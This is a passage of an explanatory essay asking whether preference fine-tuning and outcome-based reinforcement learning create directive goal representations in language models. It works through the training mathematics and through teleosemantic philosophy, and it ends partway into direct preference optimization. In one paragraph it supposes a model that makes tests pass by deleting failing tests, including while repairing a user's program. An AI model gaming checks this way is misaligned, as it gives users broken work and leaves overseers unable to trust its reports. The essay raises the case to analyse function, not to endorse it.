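# Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning and Preference Fine-Tuning as Sources of Goal Representations in Language Models

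## The two training methods and the question about goals

Preference fine-tuning and outcome-based reinforcement learning are two ways to train a language model further after it has learned to predict text. In preference fine-tuning, people judge which of two or more responses is better, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a program checks whether the model's attempt at a task succeeded, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Both methods change a model's behaviour, but it is harder to determine whether either gives the model goals, because that also depends on the function of its internal states.

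### A language model as a policy

A language model is a neural network: a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. The input is a text. The output is a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

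P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the network over a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its weights to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. The resulting model continues documents fluently but is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only been pretrained, completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training a Llama 3.1 model, responds with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then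 stops.

To write a reply, software draws one token from the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of improvement by trial and error) call such a model a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat, where the situation is the room's temperature and the actions are turning the heater on or off. For a language model, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a paper on replacing human feedback with AI feedback, defines the situation as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action as the next token. Many implementations instead treat the whole response as a single action. Both descriptions fit the same network and leave it unchanged, but they make it possible to ask which of its actions were good.

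### Where the score comes from

Developers usually start by briefly training the model to imitate well-written questions and answers through next-token prediction. After that, it responds to requests reliably enough for a person or an automated system to grade the responses.

Suppose a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One candidate reply advises a few run-throughs, some sleep and less overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run and picking the one or two points that matter most. A person reads both and prefers the second, warmer reply. There is no answer key, and another reader might choose differently. Preference fine-tuning uses large collections of these judgements. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, the comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts. In the classic version, developers train a second network,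 the reward model, to predict the judgements, and then train the language model on its scores. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) learn from the judgements without training a separate reward model.

Now suppose the request is for a Python function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. A program runs the model's code on 0, 1, and 10 and checks that it returns 0, 1, and 55. The score is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, although some developers give partial credit. Nobody has to read the code, and its style doesn't affect the score. The sample solution that Lambert prints calls itself twice at every step, which makes it very slow for large numbers, but it still scores 1 because the tests stop at 10. The checking program is called a verifier, and the literature's usual name for the method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term that Lambert and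 his co-workers coined in 2024.

### From a score to a change in the weights

The score is called the reward, and one complete attempt, from the first input to the last action, is called an episode. In the simplest form of both methods, an episode is one prompt and one response, and the reward comes only at the end. For example, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* sets the reward to zero for every token before the last. Episodes can also be much longer, as when a model edits a file, runs a command, reads the output and tries again.

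A reward carries little information by itself. Passing the tests is very informative if the model solves the problem only once in a hundred tries, but not if it always solves it. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better an attempt scored than expected. One simple way to set the expected score is to have the model attempt the same prompt several times and compare each attempt with the average of the others. If the model writes the Fibonacci function four times and one version passes, the passing attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each failing attempt has an advantage of 0 − ⅓ = −⅓. If all four had passed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

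The policy-gradient rule turns the advantage into a change in the weights:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x)

θ stands for the weights, x for the prompt, y for the response and A for the advantage, while π_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gave to that response. The gradient, ∇_θ, is the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The weights move in that direction if the advantage is positive, making the response more likely, and in the opposite direction if it is negative. A larger advantage means a larger step. Since the same weights produce every response, the step also shifts the probabilities of other responses, including responses to prompts that never appeared in training.

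The logarithm is there for a reason. What the developers want to increase is the expected reward J, the sum over all possible responses of each response's probability times its reward R. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇_θ J = Σ_y R(y) ∇_θ π_θ(y | x) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) R(y) ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x)

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so developers can estimate it by sampling responses and scoring them. They can also subtract a baseline from the reward, and the result is called the advantage. If the baseline does not depend on the response, this leaves the average unchanged and makes the estimate less noisy. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum and the step splits into one contribution per token. In the simpler algorithms, every token in the response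 gets the same advantage, including tokens that had nothing to do with the success.

Two features of this rule matter for the question about goals. The update doesn't require a theory of the environment, and the environment affects the weights through the situations the model encountered and a numerical score for the outcome. In a long episode, the probability of the full sequence of events depends partly on the environment, such as what a command prints or which tests fail. Lambert shows that the terms for the environment drop out of the gradient because changing the weights does not change how the environment works.

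The rule also doesn't specify what changes inside the network to make a response more probable. The model need not receive its reward as an input, let alone represent it. One network might pass more tests by acquiring many coding habits, and another by developing a state that represents the tests passing and steers the work toward that result. The rule is consistent with either outcome. It also applies to both training methods whenever preference fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, so if one method is better at producing goals, the reason must be something else, such as what the reward tracks or how long the episodes run.

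### Descriptive and directive representations

A state could represent the tests passing in two different ways, and an example from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) illustrates them. A man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. But suppose both lists have "butter" on them and the man has bought margarine. The detective's record is wrong, and he should correct it by changing the word to "margarine". It would be absurd for the shopper to correct his list that way, because his mistake lies in what he bought. This difference is now called direction of fit, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of the book.

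The terms "descriptive" and "directive" representation come from Millikan (1995). A descriptive representation is supposed to match the world and is true or false, while a directive representation specifies how the world is to be changed and is satisfied or unsatisfied. In her example, the same list can be either, depending on whether someone uses it to shop or to take inventory. Some representations are both at once, such as a honeybee's dance, which indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there.

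So the marks on the paper do not determine which kind of representation it is, and the same is true of activity in a neural network. Researchers might find a pattern of activity that appears whenever the tests are about to pass, but the correlation alone would not show whether the pattern is a forecast or the standard against which the model corrects its work. It is easier still to confuse representing someone's goal with having that goal. A pretrained model continuing a novel about a burglar benefits from tracking what the burglar wants, and it may have internal states that represent this. Those states describe the burglar, so they are wrong if the burglar wants something else.

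*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) rejects the popular account of beliefs as states that "aim to track the world" and desires as states that aim to impose themselves on it. This account is a metaphor, since a belief does not literally aim at anything. The obvious way to make it literal is to look at what happens when a state conflicts with the world, but this gives useful evidence and a poor definition. A belief is supposed to give way when the evidence goes against it and a desire is supposed to survive, yet people cling to beliefs against the evidence and give up desires that have come to look hopeless. Unlike the shopping list, a pattern of persistence alone provides no standard by which a mismatch counts as somebody's mistake.

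The shopper supplies that standard by using the list to buy things. Nobody uses a network's internal states this way, so if one of them is directive, its standard has to come from somewhere else. The most promising source is the training history that produced the state and kept it. Theories of function try to explain how a history can give something a function. But many states affect behaviour without representing anything, as when a tap below the knee makes the leg kick, so affecting behaviour isn't enough to make a state a representation. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, notes that work on representation has mostly concerned descriptive content, even though neuroscientists and psychologists regularly ascribe other kinds, to motor commands for example. She asks what makes a directive state, one that shapes what a system does, a representation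 at all.

### The question

The question about goals is whether, and to what degree, a training method gives a model's internal states the job of bringing about conditions in the world. "Job" means that the state can fail at something, as a shopping list goes unfulfilled when the shop has run out of butter. "Conditions in the world" means that success depends on something beyond the model and its text, such as whether a program runs. Degree matters because one state may set off only a single fixed behaviour, while another can bring about the same result by whatever route is available.

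None of this settles whether language models are conscious or understand anything. The shopping list is directive without being conscious or understanding what is written on it. A model's statements about its goals are also weak evidence, since either training method can make a sentence like "I want to help you" more probable regardless of what is happening inside the model.

Outcome-based training uses tests that pass or fail in the world, while preference fine-tuning uses raters' judgments of text. This difference alone doesn't show that outcome-based training is the likelier source of goal representations. A rater's approval is also an event in the world, and three tests on a Fibonacci function check only a small part of what the user wanted.

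Comparing the two methods is harder in the models people generally use, because the leading ones of 2026 go through both kinds of training. Lambert reports that reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, get a great deal of outcome-based training and still use large amounts of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The makers of ChatGPT and Claude do not publish their full recipes. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did describe how it trained its R1 model. It used a first round of imitation, a long run of reinforcement learning on checkable problems, more imitation, and a last round that mixed verifiers with reward models for preferences. Pretraining took 2.8 million hours of processor time, compared with 147,000 for the reinforcement learning. A directive state in a finished model could therefore come from either method, or it could come from pretraining,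 with the later stages only training the model to use it. Telling these origins apart requires models that differ in a single stage. A few exist, including two in the Tülu 3 family, one with instruction tuning alone and another with preference fine-tuning added.

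## How training can give an internal state the job of bringing something about

A shopping list gets its standard of success from the shopper, but a network's internal states have no such user to set one. In teleosemantic theories, the standard comes from the state's function. What a state represents depends on what it is for, which depends on why it is there. Philosophers developed these theories for animals, and some now apply them to language models. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that models like ChatGPT meet key conditions of teleosemantics, and also of theories that explain representation by information, causes or structure.

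### What a state is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts, because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more offspring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most teleosemanticists take a thing's function to be whatever past selection favoured in things of its type. They call this account etiological because it defines function by causal history. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, which is why it counts as diseased. Representations must also be able to fail, because there would be little reason to say that a state represented anything if it could never be false or unfulfilled.

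Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, calls these "proper functions" and notes that something may rarely perform its function. The eyeblink reflex usually occurs when nothing is about to enter the eye, but it persists because it occasionally keeps something out. Most desires may likewise go unsatisfied, as long as the occasional successes explain why creatures have a system for forming desires and acting on them. In her account, a representation is directive when it has the function of guiding the mechanisms that use it so that they bring about the condition it specifies.

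Her definition therefore involves a producer of the representation and a user. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the hen is the producer and the chicks are the users. The call has the function of bringing the chicks to the food, so it is directive. It can do that only if there is food where she calls, so it is also descriptive. The chicks go to the food without having to infer that they should from a belief that it is there and a desire to eat. Millikan considers such two-sided states more primitive than purely descriptive or purely directive ones. A goal that an animal doesn't yet know how to reach is useless until the animal can combine it with information about its surroundings. A language model could plausibly have states like the hen's call. For example, a state that arises when a test fails and leads directly to another edit would describe the failure and direct the repair.

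Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, sets out how a state's user determines what the state describes. Suppose the user responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the user's function is to achieve an end E. Then R represents C, the condition under which B will achieve E. For example, vervet monkeys look up when they hear a particular alarm call. This protects them if an eagle is coming, so the call means "eagle", even if clouds and aeroplanes trigger most of the calls.

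The end E can be the object of a desire, and Papineau holds that desires have functions of their own. The desire for water has the job of getting water into the body, and it has done that job even if the stomach is malfunctioning and the water does no good. Papineau calls this job the desire's specific function, the most immediate effect it is there to produce. Survival is a further function, which the desire shares with the heart, the lungs and much else.

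Every useful state in a trained network contributed to reward somehow, just as every useful organ contributed to survival. But a state that contributed to reward doesn't necessarily represent reward, because its specific function might be to get code to compile.

### Functions acquired by learning

Evolution did not produce language models, so this account helps only if learning can also create functions. Fred Dretske thought it could. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his theory, he began with states that indicate something, meaning that they occur only when the thing is there. Such a state cannot be mistaken. It becomes a representation, and capable of error, when it acquires the function of indicating, and in his 1986 work conditioning can supply that function. Suppose a rat has a brain state that occurs when a light comes on, and that pressing a lever while the light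 is on brings food. The food strengthens the link from the state to the pressing because the state indicates the light. Through learning, the state acquires the function of indicating the light, and it fails at that function if a reflection sets it off.

Dretske's rat shows how learning could produce a descriptive representation. For a directive representation, the explanation has to depend on what the state brings about. Nicholas Shea's version of teleosemantics, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), allows for this more directly. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, functions on such accounts can come from a process that stabilises some effect, such as learning from feedback. For example, a child who keeps dropping a ball changes the position of her hands until she catches it, and the catch explains why she goes on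 holding them that way.

The account also has to cover goals that nobody has had before. Millikan's example is a desire to climb Mount Everest backwards, which can have no history of success. She compares such cases to a chameleon, whose skin has a mechanism with the function of matching the animal's colour to its surroundings, which hides it from predators. If a chameleon sits on a background that no chameleon has sat on before, the resulting colour is new, but it gets the function of hiding the animal from the mechanism that produced it. Requests to a language model are often new too. If training gives a model a mechanism for turning requests into states that guide its work, a state representing "make these three tests pass" could have that function the first time it occurs.

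### Instructions and estimates

Suppose a model has an internal state that regularly leads it to run the tests during a coding task. The content of that state might be the instruction "run the tests", or it might be the description "running the tests has a high value", which could be false. Butlin (2021), in *Directive Content*, observes that philosophers had given little attention to what determines which kind of content a state has. He argues that the "Liberal View", which he thinks might be the default, is less attractive than it first appears, and that a stricter view has much in its favour.

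The contrast comes up often in reinforcement learning, where many algorithms train a network to estimate how much reward to expect. The estimate influences learning and sometimes action, but it works like the detective's list. If the estimate is 0.9 and only half of the attempts succeed, the estimate needs correcting.

One way to distinguish instructions from estimates is by how the process that uses them responds. In the signalling games David Lewis introduced in 1969, a sender observes the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who acts on it. Ward reports that several philosophers have since suggested that a signal is directive if the receiver always acts on it in the same way, and descriptive if the receiver deliberates and acts differently in different situations. She counts Butlin among those who associate directive content with a tight connection to behaviour. By this standard, the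 state in the coding model is an estimate if a later process compares it with the value of other actions, and an instruction if it leads directly to the command.

The things most tightly connected to behaviour represent nothing. Every contraction of the heart moves blood, but it would be odd to say that the heart orders the blood to move. So a tight connection to behaviour may help sort representations into kinds, but it cannot show that something is a representation.

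### Ward's account of directive representation

Ward takes up that prior problem as William Ramsey posed it in 2007. Ramsey argued that before asking what a state represents, one should say what a state has to do in a system to count as a representation. He was mainly worried about answers that count too many things as representations. If responding reliably to something were enough, the immune system would represent infections. Ward sees the same danger with states that produce action. She uses "trigger" for a state that reliably brings about one specific behaviour. An example is the firing of a motoneuron, a nerve cell that makes a muscle contract. An ordinary causal explanation covers everything a trigger does, so calling it a command adds nothing.

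She argues that directive representations explain how a system reaches the same result when conditions change. A monkey can grasp an object with different fingers and from different starting positions, and can adjust if the object is slippery or awkwardly shaped. If a single state in its premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movement, can set off whichever movement is needed, it is informative to say that the state represents grasping. Similarly, a person who needs one more ingredient for dinner might go to the grocery store or the farmers' market, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the time of day and how much cash they have. Their intention to get the ingredient explains why they would probably get it in any of these circumstances.

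On Ward's definition, a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. She takes "specific" from James Woodward's work on causation. It means, roughly, that small changes in the state produce correspondingly small changes in the outcome. States of the cerebellum that keep a person balanced contribute to throwing a ball, but they also contribute to nearly everything else a standing person does, so they don't represent throwing. Without the specificity condition, anything that kept a language model running smoothly would count as representing each of the tasks it performed.

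The other condition, state-behaviour decouplability, is that the state could produce the same result through different behaviour if circumstances changed. For example, a brain state may have only ever caused grasping by one movement. Ward still counts it as a representation if it would cause a different movement that ended in a grasp when the person lost a finger or something blocked the arm's usual path. To test a network for this, researchers have to change the circumstances and see whether the same state still produces the result, because a record of past behaviour isn't enough.

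Ward developed this account partly in opposition to Carolyn Price, whose 2001 book *Functions in Mind* also asks when talk of represented goals explains anything. Price emphasises behaviour that serves different functions on different occasions. People raise an arm to greet a friend or to shade their eyes, so the movement alone doesn't reveal its purpose, and explaining it requires mentioning the goal. The heart's pumping always has the same function, so no goal needs mentioning. Ward objects that this makes representation independent of the system's internal workings. A bacterium whips its tail sometimes to escape danger and sometimes to find food, yet it might be far too simple internally to represent either goal.

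On another reading, Price also requires that different internal states cause the movement on those different occasions. Ward thinks this still rules out too much. Some animals return to their birthplace to mate, and Price denies that a navigation system used only for this purpose needs to represent its goal. But suppose that one state in the animal makes it swim in water and fly in the air, always towards its birthplace. Ward would call that state a directive representation, since it explains how the animal keeps getting there. Her verdict seems right for language models too. A model that only ever wrote code that passed tests could be very flexible in how it did so, and it would be strange to deny that it had this goal just because it had no others.

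The most serious objection Ward considers is that almost any state looks flexible if one divides behaviour finely enough. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and someone might call these two ways of circulating blood. She offers two replies. One is that the purpose of an explanation determines which differences count, but then a state might be a representation for one researcher and not for another. The other is that two behaviours differ only if the system that uses the state treats them as different. She admits that this may only move the problem elsewhere or be circular.

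This difficulty is worse for language models than for hearts. A model can thank a user in thousands of wordings. If each wording counted as a separate behaviour, a state that made all of them more likely would seem highly flexible, even though it might only be adding a polite phrase. A model shows more flexibility if, when its program fails for lack of a software library, it installs the library, switches to another one or writes the missing function itself. These actions leave the computer in different conditions and require different next steps, which is a reason to count them as different behaviours, though not a general rule.

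Ward also has to explain why so many philosophers associate directive content with a close link to behaviour. She replies that they assume a signal is a representation and ask only which kind it is. Some of them may also have in mind a close link to a distant result that different movements could bring about, which would not conflict with her view. A teleosemanticist could accept her view by requiring that the state have the *function* of bringing about the outcome, rather than only that it contribute to the outcome in the right way.

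Finally, she concedes that neuroscientists would have to stop calling many motor states representations. She sees this as an advantage, because researchers use the word loosely and need a clear criterion. By the same criterion, many of the internal features that make a language model more likely to produce a particular phrase would not count as representations.

### Whether gradient descent is a kind of selection

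The teleosemantic version of Ward's account suits the question about training, because a function provides a standard that a state can fail to meet. But it requires training to be a process that creates functions. Natural selection acts on a population of variants, some of which leave more offspring than others. Developers usually train a single network by gradient descent, which adjusts its weights step by step, so the network has no offspring and no rival networks die out.

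Functions may not require reproduction. Millikan already understands reproduction broadly enough to include words, which speakers repeat because of their past effects on hearers. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, discuss extending selection to operant conditioning, in which the consequences of a behaviour strengthen or weaken it. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, summarises the resulting theory, in which functions can also arise when some things persist and others don't, even if nothing reproduces. Synapses in a developing brain are an example, since some last and others disappear.

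Persistence alone is too weak a criterion for having a function. Hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones, but being hard is not their function. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, therefore requires a population whose members affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. The pebbles don't meet this requirement, because one pebble's softness doesn't help another last longer. Several critics have rejected this appeal to populations, but it gives a reasonably demanding test to apply to gradient descent.

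Reinforcement learning passes the test most easily if the population is a model's attempts. In the Fibonacci example, a second passing attempt would have cut the first one's advantage from 1 to 1 − ⅓ = ⅔, so how strongly training reinforces one attempt depends on how the others did. The attempts also compete for probability, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1.

In a simplified case the parallel with evolution is exact. Suppose every possible response y had its own adjustable number, with the probability π(y) proportional to the exponential of that number, and suppose each update raised the number by a small rate η times the advantage. Then the probability of each response would change by approximately

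Δπ(y) ≈ η π(y) (R(y) − R̄)

where R(y) is the response's reward and R̄ is the average reward under the current policy. Biologists use the same formula, the replicator equation, for the share of a type in a population, with fitness in place of reward. Real language models depart from it because all of their responses share the same weights, so reinforcing one response can make many others more likely too.

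This establishes selection among responses, while the question concerns states inside the network. Attempts are over once the program has scored them, and what persists is the weights. At this level the comparison with evolution is looser. Imagine a large population of copies of one network, each with small, independent random changes to its weights, and let each copy leave offspring in proportion to its expected reward J. After one generation, the average weights would have moved by approximately

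Δθ ≈ σ² ∇_θ log J(θ)

where σ² is the variance of the random changes. If J is positive, this is the same direction that gradient methods follow to increase J. So gradient descent goes roughly where selection among slightly different networks would have gone, but without producing the networks. The forum post *Optimisation* accordingly classes gradient descent on Atari games as selective, and contrasts it with a program that chooses its moves in Connect Four by searching through their consequences.

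On an etiological theory, a state's function depends on what actually happened, so facts about what would have happened to networks that never existed aren't enough. The model's actual attempts provide a stronger argument. Suppose a state is active while the model writes a piece of code, and leads it to check the case n = 0, which it would otherwise have got wrong. The tests pass, and the update strengthens the connections through which the state influenced the successful response. The state is then more likely to have the same influence next time, partly because it helped the tests to pass. The same kind of explanation applies to the rat and the lever. Having only one network doesn't weaken it, since the rat is also a single animal.

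However, a single success doesn't show much, because the same update also reinforces any cheerful comment that the model wrote above the function. Over many attempts, the comment will appear about as often in failures as in comparable successes, so the updates that strengthen it and those that weaken it will tend to cancel. Updates will mostly strengthen the checking state, because it makes success more likely. Real training is finite and noisy, so some useless habits survive. Like the thumping of the heart, they persist without having a function. When two effects always occur together, even a long training history may not reveal which of them training favoured.

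Later training may also use a state that pretraining created. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accounts on which recent selection determines a thing's function. A penguin's flippers descend from wings, but their function is no longer flight. Similarly, a state that formed because it helped to predict text about programmers fixing bugs could acquire the function of getting bugs fixed, but only if later training strengthened it, or protected it from changes made for other purposes, because it helped to get bugs fixed. If later training merely left the state alone, its function would still be to help predict text.

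Gradient descent lacks some features of natural selection, but it can have the one that the historical theory relies on, which is that a state persists because of its effects. Pretraining has this feature too, but there the effect is to raise the probability of the next token in a text that someone else has already written.

### Functions from designers and users

Some people doubt that history settles what the parts of an AI system are for. AI systems are artefacts, and people usually judge what an artefact is for by what somebody wants it to do. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* develops this into a rival theory, in which a system has the "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it for that purpose. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if it was trained only to predict text.

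Engineers don't know what most parts of a neural network do, so they can hardly intend the parts to do it. For this reason, Hurshman (2024) concluded that such parts have no functions derived from intentions. The conference abstract gives Roman concrete as a counterexample. This concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea, and the minerals helped provide it. On this view, a component's function is whatever it does to contribute to what people use the whole system for, so the minerals' function was to form the plates.

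The proposal also allows for failure. If a component's job is to carry information about something and it stops doing so, it malfunctions and misrepresents. Historical functions also allow for failure, so the case for deployment functions rests on what people want from the explanation. Researchers who study the inside of networks want to predict failures and make models more useful. According to the abstract, they therefore need to know how components contribute to present uses, which may differ from what training once stabilised.

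If this is right, the choice between preference fine-tuning and outcome-based training would matter much less. Two models used for the same work could have components with the same functions, even if their developers had trained them differently. A company that bought a coding model and used it to write poetry would also change the functions of the model's components, even though its weights stayed the same.

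Someone who holds the historical view can reply that deployment functions, like the function of the shopping list, depend on people's goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of how anything comes to be about something in the first place would be circular if it relied on functions that themselves depend on intentions. Intentions can still be used to explain an artefact, but deployment functions cannot show that a model has a directive state in its own right, rather than a part that people find useful.

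The historical view also better describes systems that do something other than what people want. Suppose training rewarded a model for getting tests to pass, and the model often did this by deleting the tests that failed. A user now asks it to repair a program, and it deletes a test. By the standard of deployment functions, some component has malfunctioned. That is correct and useful to the user, but it doesn't explain why the model is so good at finding tests to delete. The training history does explain this, because training reinforced the responsible states partly because they led the model to delete tests.

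A defender of deployment functions could reply, using a point Papineau discusses in the case of animals, that explaining why a state exists differs from using it to explain present behaviour. One can often predict what a model will do from its current wiring alone. The historical view also implies that two networks with identical weights could have states with different functions if they had reached those weights in different ways. Researchers who only want to predict behaviour have little reason to accept this implication.

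The disagreement is still open. *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, a Danish research programme of the Pioneer Centre for AI, lists among its questions both how components' functions relate to training objectives and what role users' and designers' intentions play. The two theories are compatible. Papineau points out that earlobes can help with both hearing and temperature control, and a network component could similarly have one function from its training and another from its use. But the historical function is the relevant one for determining what a training method contributes, because the deployment function can change after training has ended.

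### Three questions for a training method

The historical account and Ward's account together suggest three questions to ask about any method of training.

Training gives an internal state the job of bringing something about only if the state's actual effects explain why training kept it. The state must have been active during training, and its effects must have made a difference to the score. Being present in the finished model or correlating with success isn't enough. If pretraining produced the state and later training never strengthened or protected it, none of its functions come from the later stage.

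The state's success conditions must lie in the world, outside the model's own output. A state whose job is to get a program to run meets this requirement, but one whose job is to make the word "certainly" appear does not, because it succeeds as soon as the model writes the word. Whatever explains why training kept a state also determines its success conditions, so they depend on what the score responded to.

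A directive representation can bring about those conditions through different behaviours. If a missing library, a wrong formula and a misnamed file all lead to the same edit, the state is a trigger. If each leads to the appropriate fix, and small changes in the state change which result the model works towards, the state meets Ward's conditions for a directive representation.

The answers can differ. The eyeblink reflex persists because of its actual effects, and it succeeds only if it keeps something out of a real eye. But it can do that in only one way, so it represents nothing by Ward's standard.

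## Preference fine-tuning: what human comparisons select for

If what the score responded to determines a state's job, then the jobs that preference fine-tuning can create depend on how developers turn people's choices into a score. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the classic method, in which developers train the reward model on people's rankings of the language model's responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and every pair in a ranking counted as a comparison, so a ranking of four gave six comparisons and a ranking of nine gave 36.

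### From choices to rewards

Raters disagree, so a reward model has to predict how often one response would win against another. Most reward models do this with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every response y has a reward r(y), and the probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y₁) − r(y₂)]))

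If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent predicted chance of being the one a rater prefers. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 2, to 88 per cent. Developers adjust the reward model's weights to maximise the predicted probability of raters' actual choices.

If 70 out of 100 raters prefer the warmer of the two replies to the user who was panicking about a presentation, the formula fits their choices when the warmer reply's reward is higher by log(70/30), or about 0.85. This gap depends only on how the raters divided, not on how much they cared. A mild preference shared by 95 raters would produce a larger gap than a strong preference shared by 70.

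The predicted preferences depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change them. The scale therefore has no natural zero and no point at which a response is good enough. A shopping list is fulfilled once everything on it is in the basket, but a comparison shows only that one response was preferred to another. One of two useless responses can still be preferred, and training would then make it more likely. A state in the model could have the function of making responses warmer, for example, and perform it to a greater or lesser degree, but the comparisons alone don't determine when that function has been fulfilled.

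### The penalty for leaving the starting model

A reward model is most reliable for responses like the ones that raters compared. If reinforcement learning goes on for long without restraint, the language model can end up writing strange text that the reward model scores highly and people dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Leaving out the prompt for brevity, they look for the policy π that maximises

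Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β · KL(π, π_ref), where KL(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise.

A little algebra gives the best policy. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β · KL(π, π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is largest when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and the results rescaled.

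Suppose there are only two possible answers. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The multipliers are exp(0) = 1 and exp(2) ≈ 7.39, which turn 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.6 and 2.96. After rescaling, the second answer has a probability of about 0.83. Here is how that policy compares with two others:

| Policy | Probability of second answer | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
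|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Optimum | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Always the second answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Always giving the better answer earns more reward, but the added penalty is larger than the added reward. With β = 5 the probability of the second answer would rise only to 0.45, and with β = 0.1 it would exceed 0.999. A response that the starting model could never write would stay at zero probability whatever its reward. Human comparisons therefore change the probabilities of responses the starting model could already write, although a very small β can make a rare response common.

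### Bayesian updating and goals

Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the penalised optimum has the form of an updated belief. In Bayesian reasoning, a prior is a set of probabilities held before evidence arrives, and a posterior is the set held afterwards. Here the prior is the starting model. The evidence is that the response is good, and the likelihood of this evidence rises with the response's reward. In the two-answer example, the evidence is 7.39 times as likely given the second answer as given the first. Prior odds of 2 to 3 for the second answer therefore become posterior odds of about 4.9 to 1, which is the same probability of 0.83.

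This could be an argument that preference fine-tuning doesn't give models goals. A pretrained model can continue a document that begins "The following reply received top marks from its readers" without having the goal of getting top marks. If preference fine-tuning permanently has the same effect as that opening, the result is still a predictor, in effect one given extra information about the text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) examines this idea as the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). The proof by Korbak and colleagues would support the hypothesis if it held in practice, but it concerns the policy that training would reach in the limit. It also doesn't cover the case where developers use no explicit penalty and instead stop training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. *Conditioning Predictive Models*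 cites experiments by Gao and colleagues which suggest that the choice between the two methods may make little difference. For the same distance, an explicit penalty yielded a higher score from the reward model but no more of the true reward that the score was meant to measure.

Even if the result held exactly, it wouldn't show that the model had no goals, partly because the Bayesian description is too easy to satisfy. Any policy π that writes only things the starting model could have written is the posterior for the reward β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]. A model that did everything it could to make tests pass would therefore fit the description as well as a model with no goals. The description also applies equally well when the rewards come from a program that runs tests, so it can't be used to distinguish between the two training methods.

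The other reason appears when the optimum is written out token by token:

π*(next token | text so far) ∝ π_ref(next token | text so far) × V(text so far, next token)

V is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the starting model might finish the response from there. Each token becomes more probable to the extent that highly rewarded responses tend to follow it. A predictor that accounts for how a text will turn out has to choose its early words partly for what they lead to, as does a writer working towards an ending. The network might do this through many habits, an internal estimate of V, or a state that specifies the ending and guides the words towards it. Only the last would be directive. The Bayesian result doesn't determine which of these a real network has.

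### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the formula for the optimum in reverse. If a policy is optimal for some reward, the reward can be recovered from the policy:

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

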